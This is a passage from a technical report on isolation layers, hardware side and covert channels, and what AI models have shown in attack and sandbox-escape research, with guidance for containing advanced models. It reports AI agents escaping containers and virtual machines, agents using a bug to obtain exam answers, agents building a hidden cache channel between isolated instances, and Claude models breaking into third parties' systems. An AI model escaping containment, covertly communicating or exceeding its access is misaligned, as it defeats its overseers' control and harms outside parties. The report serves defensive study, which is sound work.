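| Containers | Separate | Shared | Shared unless the operator assigns cores | Shared | Same chips, sometimes the same pages | Shared |
| gVisor sandboxes | Separate | Own gVisor kernels above a shared host kernel | Shared unless the operator assigns cores | Shared | Same chips, sometimes the same pages | Shared |
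| MicroVMs and other virtual machines | Separate | Own kernels above a shared hypervisor | Depends on the operator's scheduling | Usually shared | Same chips, and the same pages if the host merges duplicates | Shared |
| Virtual machines with their own cores | Separate | Own kernels above a shared hypervisor | Separate | Often shared | Same chips | Shared |
| Separate machines | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Shared if both use the same service |

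For timing side channels, a container is no different from an ordinary process. Containers and gVisor make the host harder to take over, but they do not separate the cores, caches or memory chips.

Programs that share a kernel also share its cached files, locks and tables. Opening a file takes less time if the kernel has recently loaded it for another program, so the delay can reveal that program's activity. The kernel can also reach every program's memory, which makes it a valuable target for speculative-execution attacks. Virtual machines have their own kernels, but they share a hypervisor that can reach all of their memory, so it carries the same risks.

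A core contains small, fast caches, a record of past branches used to predict future ones, and a limited number of arithmetic units. When two parties take turns on a core, the first leaves traces that can slow down the second or cause wrong branch predictions in it. With simultaneous multithreading (SMT, which Intel calls hyperthreading), both run on the core at once, and each can detect when the other keeps a unit busy.

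Programs on different cores can still push each other's data out of the last-level cache. They also compete for access to the memory chips, so heavy use by one delays the other. Some hypervisors save memory by keeping one copy of pages that are identical across virtual machines. Writing to such a page takes longer because the hypervisor has to copy it first, and the delay reveals that another virtual machine had a page with the same contents. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says in *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* that its virtual machines never share pages.

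Storage and network services queue requests, so one program can delay another's by sending many of its own. These delays can carry a signal, even between programs on different machines. Lampson's service signalled in much the same way, by varying its load.

Processes, containers and virtual machines don't hide how long a program takes to answer a request. AWS gives the example of a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. A wrong guess takes slightly longer to reject if its first characters are correct, and someone on a distant machine may be able to measure the difference. Making every comparison take the same time would prevent this leak.

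### Attacks that crossed hardware boundaries

Since May 2025, researchers have published at least five attacks that crossed a boundary between privilege levels or virtual machines despite the standard defences of the time.

| Attack | Boundary crossed | Processors affected | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch Privilege Injection (May 2025) | Program to kernel, virtual machine to hypervisor | All recent Intel processors | 5.6 KiB per second from the kernel |
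| Training Solo (May 2025) | Program to kernel, virtual machine to hypervisor | Many Intel generations, including the newest at the time, and some Arm processors | 1.7 and 17 KB per second from the kernel, 8.5 KB per second from the hypervisor |
| L1TF Reloaded (August 2025) | One virtual machine to another | Older Intel processors, up to the Coffee Lake generation | About 1 byte per second |
| VMScape (September 2025) | Virtual machine to the host program that runs it | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5, several Intel generations, some Hygon processors | 32 bytes per second on AMD Zen 4 |
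| Interrupt Injection (August 2026) | Program to kernel | Intel and AMD, with a complete attack on AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes per second at 92% accuracy |

All these attacks except L1TF Reloaded are forms of Spectre variant 2, in which the processor mispredicts where a jump leads. As a defence, processors label each prediction with its privilege level, and kernels clear old predictions at certain switches.

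The labels can be wrong, as Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi showed in *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025). Intel processors update predictions and privilege levels at slightly different moments, so a prediction from an ordinary program can end up with the kernel's label. Intel fixed this with new microcode, the low-level code that controls parts of a processor. According to Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025), the fix's effect on standard benchmarks was within normal variation. HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short* reported that the researchers, at ETH Zurich, measured a slowdown of up to 2.7%, and 1.6–8.3% for alternative software fixes. By either measurement, the microcode slows programs far less than the repairs V8's developers tried.

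VUSec's *Training Solo* found that an attacker may be able to make the kernel's own code train the predictor. The resulting predictions correctly carry the kernel's label, so even perfect separation between privilege levels would not prevent this. VUSec also found two hardware flaws that broke the separation itself and revived attacks between programs and between virtual machines. Intel responded with microcode updates and a new instruction that clears part of the branch history, and worked with Linux developers to change how the kernel arranges its jumps. VUSec's summary of these fixes gives no performance figures.

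VMScape exploited a gap in Linux's defences against Spectre variant 2. A hypervisor often includes a program on the host, such as QEMU, that emulates devices for the virtual machine. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE*, the kernel applied the defences when switching between processes, but this program can run after the virtual machine pauses without a process switch. The ETH Zurich researchers found the problem on AMD's Zen processors and Intel's Coffee Lake, according to the abstract reprinted by Semiconductor Engineering, and Linux's developers list further Intel generations. Kaspersky judged the leak fast enough to steal encryption keys. Linux now clears the predictions before the host program runs. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* puts the typical slowdown at about 1%.

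There is always a gap between clearing the predictor and the processor's next use of it, and Trujillo and Yan's *TONTOU* showed that an attacker can contaminate the predictor during this gap. Their attack found and read a Linux system's password hashes in five of ten attempts. AMD has released a patch, but MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* warns that clearing the predictor a second time could make the attack more reliable on Intel processors. Newer Intel processors have an instruction that appears to help. Keeping interrupts (brief pauses in which the processor handles other work) out of the gap would probably reduce performance too much.

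In November 2026, Google Cloud told customers about three side channels in AMD's Turin server processors that could expose data between processes inside a virtual machine, according to *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026). Customers had to patch their own operating systems and then stop and restart their virtual machines. A cloud company's update therefore may not protect programs in the same virtual machine from one another.

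These attacks show that neither a process nor a virtual machine is a complete barrier. Both are still stronger than a language-level sandbox, because an attacker outside the secret's address space must rely on code in the kernel or hypervisor, or on a hardware flaw that crosses the boundary. Vendors have fixed the known cases, and the overhead was modest where it was measured.

Ordinary software bugs can expose far more data. Researchers used a flaw in KVM, Linux's built-in hypervisor, to read 127 GB of a DigitalOcean host's memory from a virtual machine, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). Training Solo, at its top rate of 17 KB per second, would take about 86 days to read that much. A different kernel flaw let a virtual machine read host memory in the live sandboxes of Vercel, a cloud company, according to The Hacker News'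 *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026).

### From one cloud customer to another

L1TF Reloaded is the best evidence of what such an attack can do on a commercial cloud. For their paper *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues rented virtual machines from Google and AWS through ordinary accounts, with both companies' permission and on hosts with no other customers. They received no inside information about the companies' systems.

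The attack combines two weaknesses known since 2018. L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF) lets a virtual machine on an older Intel processor read whatever is in its core's fastest cache. Cloud companies responded by emptying this cache at certain points before a virtual machine runs and by keeping other customers off the core. But the hypervisor still runs on that core, and Hertogh and colleagues could make it speculatively load other customers' data into the cache.

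On Google's cloud, the attack recovered a web server's private key in 25 of 28 runs, taking 14.2 hours on average. All ten runs on a machine deliberately kept busy also succeeded, taking 15.2 hours on average, so noise from other customers is a weak defence against this attack.

The time needed for a real theft can be much longer than the leakage rate suggests. The key had 2,048 bits, so the successful runs in the main test averaged

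2,048 bits ÷ (14.2 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 0.04 bits per second,

about 200 times slower than the raw rate of one byte per second. Reading the key took only 0.4 hours. The rest went on finding a starting point in the host's memory, then the victim's virtual machine and the web server inside it. An attacker who had already done this could probably take more secrets from the same server much faster.

On AWS, the attack read some of the host's own data but nothing belonging to another virtual machine. AWS keeps customers' memory out of the hypervisor's address space, so the hypervisor could not load it by mistake. Saidi says in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that customers' data was not at risk. The experiment supports this for the attack as published, but Hertogh and colleagues did not check whether customers' data might leak from other places, such as input and output buffers. They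 also warn that even harmless-looking host data can help an attacker exploit a different bug.

Chrome's developers had followed the same principle when they kept each site's data out of other sites' processes. This separation works better than searching for vulnerable code. Google tried to remove the relevant pattern from KVM in 2020, but the researchers still found a usable example.

Both companies have since installed a Linux patch that fixes the example, and Google has added a defence called address space isolation on its vulnerable processors. This defence normally keeps sensitive data out of the memory the hypervisor can access, and gives it access to more memory only when necessary. Hertogh and colleagues say that removing data from the hypervisor's reach has little effect on performance, but they give no figure for Google's system. On affected processors, the only complete software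 fix for L1TF is to turn off the hardware that translates virtual machines' memory addresses, which cloud companies consider too expensive.

Intel said in May 2025 that it knew of no real-world use of attacks of this general kind, but this is weak reassurance because neither Google's nor Amazon's monitoring detected the attack during several months of work. VUSec cautions against concluding that Google and Amazon are unusually insecure, since both helped with the research and less open companies may be worse.

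### Defences that remove sharing

An operator can avoid many of these leaks by giving neighbours less hardware in common.

| Defence | What it closes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Flushing predictors and small caches on a switch | Leaks through what the previous party left on the core | Simultaneous use of a core, the last-level cache |
| Turning off SMT | Leaks between two parties running on one core at once | Traces left by the previous party, the last-level cache |
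| Core scheduling | Simultaneous leaks between customers who distrust each other | Leaks from the hypervisor or kernel, the last-level cache |
| Cache partitioning | Leaks through one party pushing another's data out of the last-level cache | Competition for memory access, everything on a shared core |
| Dedicated hosts | All hardware channels between customers within a machine | Shared storage and network services, leaks among one customer's own programs |

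Core scheduling keeps SMT on but lets two parties use a core at the same time only if they trust each other. This preserves most of SMT's benefit for a customer with several busy threads, but can leave part of a core idle when a customer has only one.

These controls work best together. In Hertogh and colleagues' analysis of L1TF, flushing the cache while any two customers can share a core leaves everyone's data exposed, because a neighbour can refill the cache immediately. Turning off SMT without flushing also exposes everyone, because the previous customer's data stays in the cache. If SMT is off and the cache is flushed every time a virtual machine starts running, an attacker can read only its own data. Combining flushes with core scheduling protects other customers from a direct attack but leaves the hypervisor exposed, and L1TF Reloaded exploited that gap. A stricter form of core scheduling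 pauses the core's other thread whenever the hypervisor runs, but this greatly reduces performance.

A proposal called Quarantine instead gives the kernel or hypervisor its own cores, so that customers' programs never share a core with it. This would stop leaks through a core's private state, including L1TF Reloaded, but its designers did not report how it performs with more than one virtual machine.

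Cache partitioning reserves part of the last-level cache for each party, either through controls in the processor or by giving each party memory whose addresses map to a different part of the cache. Each party then has less cache, and a machine with thousands of small sandboxes soon runs out of useful partitions.

AWS gives most virtual machines their own cores for as long as they run. Its cheaper "burstable" machines may share a core, but never at the same time, and AWS clears the core's state between them. Some virtual machines still share a last-level cache. A customer can avoid this by renting one large enough to fill a whole processor, which on a typical two-processor Intel server means half the largest size.

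A customer can also rent a dedicated host, which keeps other customers' programs off the machine. The customer still has to isolate its own untrusted programs from one another if they share that host.

Confidential virtual machines protect a guest from its host. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, encrypts the guest's memory and stops the hypervisor from reading or changing it. XCA's *Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL* describe ways for an attacker who controls the hypervisor to get around this protection. Even when it works as intended, SEV-SNP does not confine a hostile guest, and it may make supervision harder because the host cannot inspect the guest's memory.

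### Why covert channels are harder to close

Preventing two cooperating programs from communicating is harder than protecting an unwilling victim. Let *R* be the set of resources that two programs share, and let Uᵣ(*s*) describe how the sending program uses resource *r* when it holds the secret *s*. The secret can leak through shared resources only if

Uᵣ(s₁) ≠ Uᵣ(s₂) for some *r* in *R* and some pair of secrets s₁ and s₂.

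When a victim leaks information unwillingly, a defender can change *U* by rewriting the victim's program, or change *R* by removing a resource. In a covert channel the attacker chooses *U*, so the defender can change only *R*, and a single remaining resource may be enough to keep the channel open.

Keeping customers' memory out of the hypervisor's address space protected AWS, but it does not help here either, because the sender already has the data and only has to influence something the receiver can measure. The sender can also choose when to send, whereas an unwilling victim may use its key briefly and at unpredictable times.

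Suppose that an operator has removed every shared resource except a storage service. Once a second, the sender either keeps the service busy or leaves it idle, and the receiver misjudges which 30% of the time. By the capacity formula from Lampson's problem, each attempt carries

1 − H(0.3) ≈ 0.12 bits.

With ideal coding, the pair could send a 128-bit key in about 18 minutes, or roughly 10,000 bits in a day. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much data a slow, unreliable channel can carry when nobody interrupts it.

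The operator could close this channel by giving each program a fixed share of the service at fixed times, whether or not the program needs it. That wastes capacity, the kind of performance penalty Lipner considered unreasonable. Defences can also create channels. For example, emptying a cache between programs may take longer if the previous program changed more of its contents, so a sender can influence the length of the pause unless the system makes every pause equally long.

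Dedicated hosts remove most of *R*, so they are the strongest of these controls for two programs that must not communicate, such as copies of an AI model that should work independently. The operator also has to give the two programs separate storage and network services, or limit how precisely each can observe the other's use of shared ones. If a channel has to remain, the operator can keep a secret out of it by never giving that secret to the sender.

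## What AI systems have been shown to do

Specialists in processor security built the attacks on browsers, cloud platforms and virtual machines described so far. An AI model might take over some of that work without being able to do all of it, so it helps to separate four abilities, roughly in order of difficulty:

- reproducing a published attack by writing a program that works
- adapting a published attack to a different processor or victim
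- finding a new instance of a known class, meaning an unreported leak whose general cause researchers already understand
- finding a new class, as the discoverers of Spectre did when they showed that discarded work can leak secrets

Across the projects below, AI systems did everything on this list except find a new class. In each project, people supplied something important, such as reference material, measuring tools or the final analysis.

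### Reproducing and adapting published attacks

*uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could write working demonstrations of two known attacks. Spectre variant 1 gets past a bounds check. In Prime+Probe, an older attack, a program fills part of a shared cache and then times how long its own data takes to read, which lets it detect another program's activity. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and the open model Qwen3-Coder, all released between May 2024 and July 2025.

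Without help, the models did badly. GPT-4o produced a working Spectre program in two of ten attempts, and the other two models failed every time. No model produced a working Prime+Probe program. The models generally knew most of the parts of each attack, but they left one out or put it in the wrong place, and one faulty part is enough to stop the leak. If an attack had ten parts and a model got each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole program would work in only

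0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

of attempts. That example is invented, but it shows why modest help with the weakest parts can make a large difference.

uGen supplies that help in four steps:

1. A model writes the attack without assistance, and the system compares the result with a correct implementation to find the gaps.
2. For each part that the model repeatedly gets wrong, the system writes a reference note.
3. The model tries to fill the gap with the note in hand. If it still fails, a human expert can revise the note.
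4. The model writes a complete program from scratch. One agent does the writing and another checks whether the program really leaks, with access to the notes and to tools that measure the target processor.

The table gives the share of successful attempts, out of ten in each case except the last row.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre on AMD, no notes | 0% | 20% | 0% |
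| Spectre on AMD | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Spectre on Intel | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Spectre on Arm | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| Prime+Probe on AMD, no notes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prime+Probe on AMD | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Prime+Probe on Intel | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Prime+Probe on Arm | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Spectre on AMD, five other victim functions | 60–80% | 60–80% | 40–80% |

With only ten attempts per cell, the ranking of the models is unreliable. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals for nine successes (60% to 98%) and six successes (31% to 83%) overlap. But the difference between no successes and nine is much too large to be due to chance.

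The evidence for adaptation comes from the results on different processors and victims. Processors differ in cache layout and in how much longer a miss takes than a hit, so a program that works on one often fails on another until a specialist adjusts it. uGen made those adjustments itself by measuring each machine. For the last row, the researchers chose functions that their standard Spectre program could not attack without changes. Each model got five attempts at each function.

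A finished program cost between $1.15 and $3.01 on average and took roughly four to seven minutes. This required considerable help, though. The notes for Claude Sonnet 4 needed no human editing, but an expert revised one of Qwen3-Coder's six Spectre notes and five of GPT-4o's eight. Notes made for one model worked much less well for another.

In a separate experiment, Dipta and colleagues took parts of the system away. They used Qwen3-Coder to attack the Arm processor with Spectre.

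| Set-up | Successes in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| One agent with measuring tools | 0 |
| One agent with measuring tools and notes | 5 |
| Two agents with notes but no specialised measuring tools | 1 |
| Two agents with measuring tools and notes | 7 |

When its program leaked nothing, the lone agent often attributed the failure to the processor's defences or to noise and stopped looking for its own mistake. Removing the specialised tools hurt performance even more than removing the second agent. This is mildly encouraging for language-level sandboxes, because they also deny untrusted code many of the measurements the tools provided. However, the result comes from one model on one processor, and a stronger model might depend less on the tools.

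The tests were also easier than stealing a real secret. The Spectre test required recovering at least half the bytes of a secret that the researchers had written into the task. If half of a 128-bit key were wrong, an attacker who knew which bytes to distrust would still face 2⁶⁴ possibilities. The Prime+Probe test only required a program to detect a small delay caused by the victim. The programs were ordinary machine code and had precise timers, which JavaScript and WebAssembly do not offer. Nobody asked the models to get past the defences of a browser or of Cloudflare's platform.

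Dipta and colleagues say uGen produces no new attacks. They expect it to help defenders test their own machines more than it helps attackers, who would have to do much more work to build a real exploit. That judgement was fair for the models they tested, but all three are now old, so those models' success rates are better read as a minimum for current systems than as an estimate.

Covert channels are easier for a model to use than side channels because it can control both ends. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that agents in separate virtual machines exchanged test messages through shared hardware when asked to, in containment tests covered in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

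### Searching a processor for new leaks

AI systems other than language models can also look for side channels. In *μRL*, Tol, Derya and Sunar (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. Their program learned to assemble short sequences of processor instructions that cause transient execution, the discarded processor work that the Spectre and Meltdown attacks rely on.

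The difficulty is the number of possibilities. On one of the two Intel designs they studied, Skylake-X, the program could choose from 12,598 instructions and build sequences of up to ten. Even without counting the different data each instruction can work on, that gives

12,598¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴¹

sequences of the full length. A machine that tried a billion per second would need about 3 × 10²⁴ years. Random testing can cover only a tiny part of this space, and Tol and colleagues argue that it works mainly close to attacks that people already know.

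Their program instead builds a sequence one instruction at a time and runs it on the real processor. It then receives a reward that depends on signs of discarded work and on whether a test secret leaked. Over many attempts it adjusts its settings θ to increase

J(θ) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T],

the total reward it can expect over a sequence, where r_t is the reward at step *t*. The learning method limits how much each update can change the program's choices, so that one lucky result does not wreck what it has already learned.

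Tol and colleagues collected 27 days of data on Skylake-X and 20 on Raptor Lake, a newer Intel design. The average reward rose during training, and the sequences grew longer as the program learned to avoid instructions that would stop execution with an error. The researchers examined the highest-scoring sequences by hand and identified eight mechanisms that, to their knowledge, nobody had documented. Three worked on Skylake-X and seven on Raptor Lake, with two common to both.

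In a like-for-like comparison, the new mechanisms leaked between 30 and 279 kilobits per second where they worked, while most of the known mechanisms leaked a few hundred. Compiler writers in particular should worry that an instruction Intel documents as making later instructions wait for earlier ones did not always prevent transient execution.

Still, each mechanism is only one part of an attack, a new way to make a processor do work that it will discard. An attacker also needs a secret that this work can access. To show that a mechanism could read the kernel's memory, Tol and colleagues switched off the Linux protection that normally hides this memory from programs and read a value they had chosen in advance. They did not look for real software that the mechanisms could exploit. They also observed the processor only through its performance counters and did not explore how settings such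 as hyperthreading would affect the results.

The paper describes the eight mechanisms as new classes, but by the definition used here they are new instances, because all of them produce transient execution and the researchers detected them through traces in the cache, as with Spectre and Meltdown. Recent AI is also not always needed for this kind of discovery. Tol and colleagues cite Transynther, an earlier tool that found a previously unknown Meltdown-type attack by randomly varying attacks of that type.

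### Finding leaks in an operating system

In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a larger part in the search. Their system, SCAgent, looks for leaks in the information that Apple's iOS gives to ordinary apps, such as how busy the whole phone is. An app cannot read another app's data from this information, but it may be able to work out what the user is doing. The researchers assumed a malicious app with no special permissions and a plausible reason to run in the background.

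SCAgent first uses an agent to explore popular apps as a user would, and a language model to judge which activities are sensitive enough to be worth spying on. The agent runs on Android, where such agents work better, and the researchers then carry out the corresponding activities on iPhones.

Next, a language model reads system documentation and proposes signals that might reveal each activity. Because the model sometimes invents system behaviour, a verifier checks whether each proposal agrees with the documentation, whether an ordinary app could take the measurement, and whether the signal differs between activities. Rejected proposals go back to the model as feedback. Finally, a separate AI model learns to recognise activities from a small number of recordings, so the researchers do not have to train a new classifier for each signal.

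The system found 39 previously unreported ways to take such measurements, across 24 system interfaces. The table shows how often the complete attack identified the right one of 100 apps or 100 websites, where guessing would succeed 1% of the time.

| Signals used | App in use | Website visited |
|---|---|---|
| All signals | 98.1% | 96.7% |
| Only signals absent from earlier iOS studies | 95.0% | 90.1% |

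If Apple had blocked every signal used in the earlier studies (second row), the attack would have lost only three percentage points on apps and fewer than seven on websites. Blocking only known leaks is therefore a weak defence against a system that can search for others.

Most of these tests used iOS 15 and 16. On the newer iOS 26.4.2, SCAgent still identified websites with 96.5% accuracy, and apps with 82.0% in a smaller test. Xu and colleagues reported the leaks to Apple in January 2026, and Apple was still examining them when the paper was written.

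Researchers had already shown that system statistics reveal what users do, so these are new instances of a known class. The project excluded attacks that measure the processor's caches directly, and Xu and colleagues say that extending the method to such attacks would require new measurements, noise models and checks. SCAgent is therefore good evidence that language models can help find side channels, but it provides little evidence about whether they can find another flaw like Spectre.

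### New processor flaws and new classes

It is hard to tell how much AI has contributed to more recent discoveries of processor flaws. Manoharan (2026), in *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing*, announced that Intel had joined a programme in which companies use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair vulnerabilities. Intel's decision suggests that it expects the model to be useful, but does not show that the model has found a processor flaw. Credits for published attacks are also inconclusive. Kovacs attributes Branch Target Reuse to VUSec's researchers, but researchers may use AI tools for anything from checking code to generating the original idea.

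In software, where there is more experience, the evidence suggests that AI speeds up the discovery of known classes of bugs. Intel's *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* argues that Mythos sped up the discovery of the same underlying class of bugs without changing their distribution. LWN (2026), a Linux news site, quotes a stronger statement about Mythos Preview, that there is "no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find that this model can't". The two claims are compatible, because a model could match human experts in every category they recognise without adding a new one.

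Whether a vulnerability belongs to a new class or is another instance of a known one is partly a matter of judgment. Spectre variant 4 exploited a different kind of processor guess from variant 1, so it could be called a new class, though a stricter definition would treat every later variant as a detail of the original discovery. Under either definition, μRL could not have been the first to discover that transient execution was dangerous, because it was instructed to look for transient execution.

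### Could a model have discovered Spectre?

Spectre is a poor test of whether GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 can find a new class of vulnerability, because their training data includes material about it. GPT-4o's training data extends to October 2023 and Claude Sonnet 4's to March 2025, more than five and seven years, respectively, after Spectre was disclosed. By then, research papers, demonstration programs and the source code of many fixes were public.

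The problem is easier to see as a ratio. The weight of a successful test as evidence of real discovery depends on

P(success | the model can discover) ÷ P(success | the model can only recall).

For a model that has memorized Spectre well, both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is too, and a success provides almost no evidence. Dipta and colleagues noticed that the programs their models wrote often resembled the standard published ones, with some parts rearranged. Even their test on other victim functions has this problem, because Paul Kocher, one of Spectre's discoverers, published those functions in 2018.

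Failures are somewhat more informative. Two of the three models in uGen could not produce a working Spectre attack without help, even though they had years of published explanations to draw on. They probably could not have produced one in 2017, before those explanations existed. But a model might recognise that work the processor discards leaves traces and still be unable to write a program that measures them.

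A developer could instead train a model only on text from before Horn's report to chip makers in June 2017. That would be expensive, and the model would have less training data than current ones. The data would also need careful checking, since many web pages and manuals that look old contain later edits. The experimenters would also have to avoid revealing the answer in their questions. For example, asking a model whether a processor's wrong predictions leave measurable traces would reveal most of the discovery.

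μRL illustrates how easily this happens. Its learning program did not need to read about Spectre, because the people who designed the reward already knew about it. They decided that discarded work was worth finding and that the cache was the place to look. In 2017 those decisions were the hard part.

New flaws offer a fairer test while only their discoverers and the affected companies know about them. Researchers could give a model the same processor and software, without internet access, and see whether it finds the same flaw. The model's training would still need to have ended before information about the flaw became public, and public repairs can give clues before the announcement. Linux's fix for Branch Target Reuse might have done so almost three months ahead. Most such flaws are also variants of Spectre, so finding one would demonstrate a new instance of a known type of flaw.

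It is unclear how large a leap Spectre was. Cache timing attacks were more than a decade old by 2017, and several teams reported the new flaws to chip makers within months of one another, which suggests that the necessary ideas were available to people who knew the field well. But processors had used speculative execution for more than twenty years before those teams connected it to cache timing. A confirmed discovery by a model of a comparable new class of attack would show that models can make such discoveries, but no number of failures on old examples could rule this out.

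### Software flaws as the easier route

Language models have a much stronger record with ordinary software flaws. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, first published March 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 container scenarios. Each contains a known weakness, such as a careless setting or an unpatched bug, and the model has to read a file on the machine outside the container. That machine is itself a virtual machine, so a successful escape does no harm.

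In the first round, the best models succeeded in about half of their attempts overall. They did well on scenarios that a professional could solve in under half an hour, succeeded in 40% of attempts at medium difficulty, and never solved the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost about a dollar, which makes repetition cheap. On a scenario where a model succeeds 40% of the time, five independent attempts would give it a

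1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

chance of at least one escape.

The results were out of date within two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every scenario in at least one of five attempts. It had a larger computing budget than the earlier models, so the two rounds are not directly comparable. In all 14 failed attempts, the sandbox stopped responding, usually because the model had crashed it.

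Marchand and colleagues left hardware side channels out of their benchmark because, they said, these require specialised equipment and timing conditions unsuited to a standard test. The timing concern is reasonable, but Spectre does not require specialised equipment. The benchmark shows that models are good at software escapes, but it does not measure their ability to use hardware side channels.

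A test by the security company Trail of Bits comes closer to a direct comparison, because one model had both routes available on the same machine. The company's *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes how, in August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber tried to escape a standard virtual machine on an engineer's computer. The engineer counts three escapes, though the first attempt crashed the host before it finished. The model then escaped through software flaws still present in the computer's older operating system. After the engineer rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, the model found several previously unknown flaws and used some of them to escape again.

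The model also tried to read the host's memory through processor flaws. Conditions were unusually favourable because the engineer had switched off the operating system's defences against such flaws, but the model still found the method too unreliable. It did not escape from Firecracker, a microVM with far less software to attack. It did crash the machine through kernel flaws already fixed in newer versions, and the engineer thought the model might have succeeded with more time.

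This is a single test by one engineer on one computer, with an agent that started outside the virtual machine and could send commands into it. It is also better evidence of which route the model chose than of what it could do, because a model that can switch to an easier route has little reason to spend days improving a difficult one.

In the best-known real case, AI agents also escaped through a software bug. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had used the previously unknown bug to get out of a test environment while trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity exam, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*.

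### Does the easier route make side channels unimportant?

These results invite a simple argument. An attacker with a goal *g* will take the cheaper route, so the cost of reaching that goal is

C(g) = min(C_software(g), C_side(g)).

While software flaws are cheaper, making side channels harder to use does not raise this minimum, and a defender should spend the money elsewhere.

This argument is largely right for an operator who runs agents in ordinary containers, or in virtual machines that get updates late. Trail of Bits' model escaped from such a virtual machine within hours, and better protection against Spectre would not have stopped it. The argument becomes weaker as software flaws get harder to find, and the AI models that exploit those flaws can also help remove them.

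The statement in LWN is optimistic about this. Its argument is that attackers have benefited from bugs that machines could not find, because an attacker can spend months of expert work finding just one. Once machines can find all of them with little effort, defenders can find them too. If that is correct, C_software will rise in well-maintained systems until side channels take less effort than software bugs for some attackers.

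The process will probably be slow. Intel warns that patching alone will not be enough now that AI has shortened the time between a bug's introduction and its discovery. Fixes also have to be deployed. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw that the company found with an internal research model in EDK II, the open-source project behind most servers' firmware (the software that starts a machine before its operating system). The fix could take months to reach machines already in use. Trail of Bits found that several of the flaws its model used had already been fixed, but the operating system's maintainers had not yet passed on the fixes.

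Side channels are likely to last longer than any individual bug. A programmer can add a missing check without noticeably slowing the program, but removing timing differences slows it more. As operators fix more of the software flaws on a shared machine, the shared caches remain, so side channels make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

The argument also depends on what the attacker wants. A side channel alone isn't enough to control the host, but it may be enough to steal a password or an access key. In the attack on Cloudflare's live service, which The Hacker News also reported, researchers recovered a login token without taking over anything. In a language-level sandbox that keeps other customers' secrets in the same process, C_side for reading a secret could already be lower than C_software, particularly if the runtime has few known bugs.

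Comparisons based on known incidents are also biased because software attacks are easier to notice than side-channel attacks. Marchand and colleagues counted crashed sandboxes as failures partly because a crash in real use would attract attention, and the engineer at Trail of Bits had to restart the computer by hand. A Spectre attack gives no such warning, so the absence of a known case in which an AI agent stole a secret this way would be weaker evidence that it hasn't happened than the absence of a known software escape would be for software attacks.

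## How to choose an isolation layer for an advanced model

An operator has to pick a layer before knowing what attack, if any, a model's code will attempt. A leakage rate alone does not settle the matter. At 12 bits per second, the rate that researchers reached on Cloudflare's live service, a 128-bit key takes about 11 seconds to leak and a 3-megabyte photograph takes 23 days. What matters is how the operator uses the sandbox, and five questions cover most of it:

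1. What secrets and systems can the code reach?
2. Who else uses the same hardware?
3. How long does the code run, counting repeats?
4. Can it send anything out?
5. Must separate instances of the model be unable to communicate?

### Working through the questions

Keeping secrets where the model can't reach them is usually the easiest protection, because a leak can't expose data that isn't there. V8's developers advise companies to run untrusted code in a separate process from any sensitive data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models to keep the access keys for the model outside the sandbox.

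A sandbox can be dangerous even if it contains nothing worth stealing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests on dedicated machines with no access to the company's sensitive systems. A misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet, and Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. An operator listing what the code can reach should therefore include systems belonging to third parties.

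Sharing hardware matters only if one program holds data that another should not see. Programs that belong to one customer and handle the same data can share a process with little risk from side channels. Programs from different customers need at least separate address spaces if either holds a secret worth a few minutes of an attacker's time.

Running time limits how much a known attack can take. Suppose that an attack leaks *r* bits per second, that the attacker's code runs for a total of *T* seconds near the secret, and that *F* of those seconds go on preparing the attack and finding the secret. If *T* is greater than *F*, the leak is at most

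*r* × (*T* − *F*) bits.

*T* has to include every run that can reach the same secret. At 12 bits per second, a script that lasts 50 milliseconds leaks less than one bit, but 214 such scripts could leak a 128-bit key if they needed no preparation. Short runs help most when *F* is large, as in the attack on Google's cloud, which spent most of its 14 hours searching. Since *r* and *F* come from published attacks, a better attack can make the calculation wrong.

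Network access caused more trouble in 2026 than any side channel. According to *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), OpenAI's agents escaped through their only permitted network route, a package service. Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents did not need that connection. Keirstead would have had them request software packages from a person or another agent, with the packages delivered to a read-only location. Keirstead added that high-security tests commonly use a data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction.

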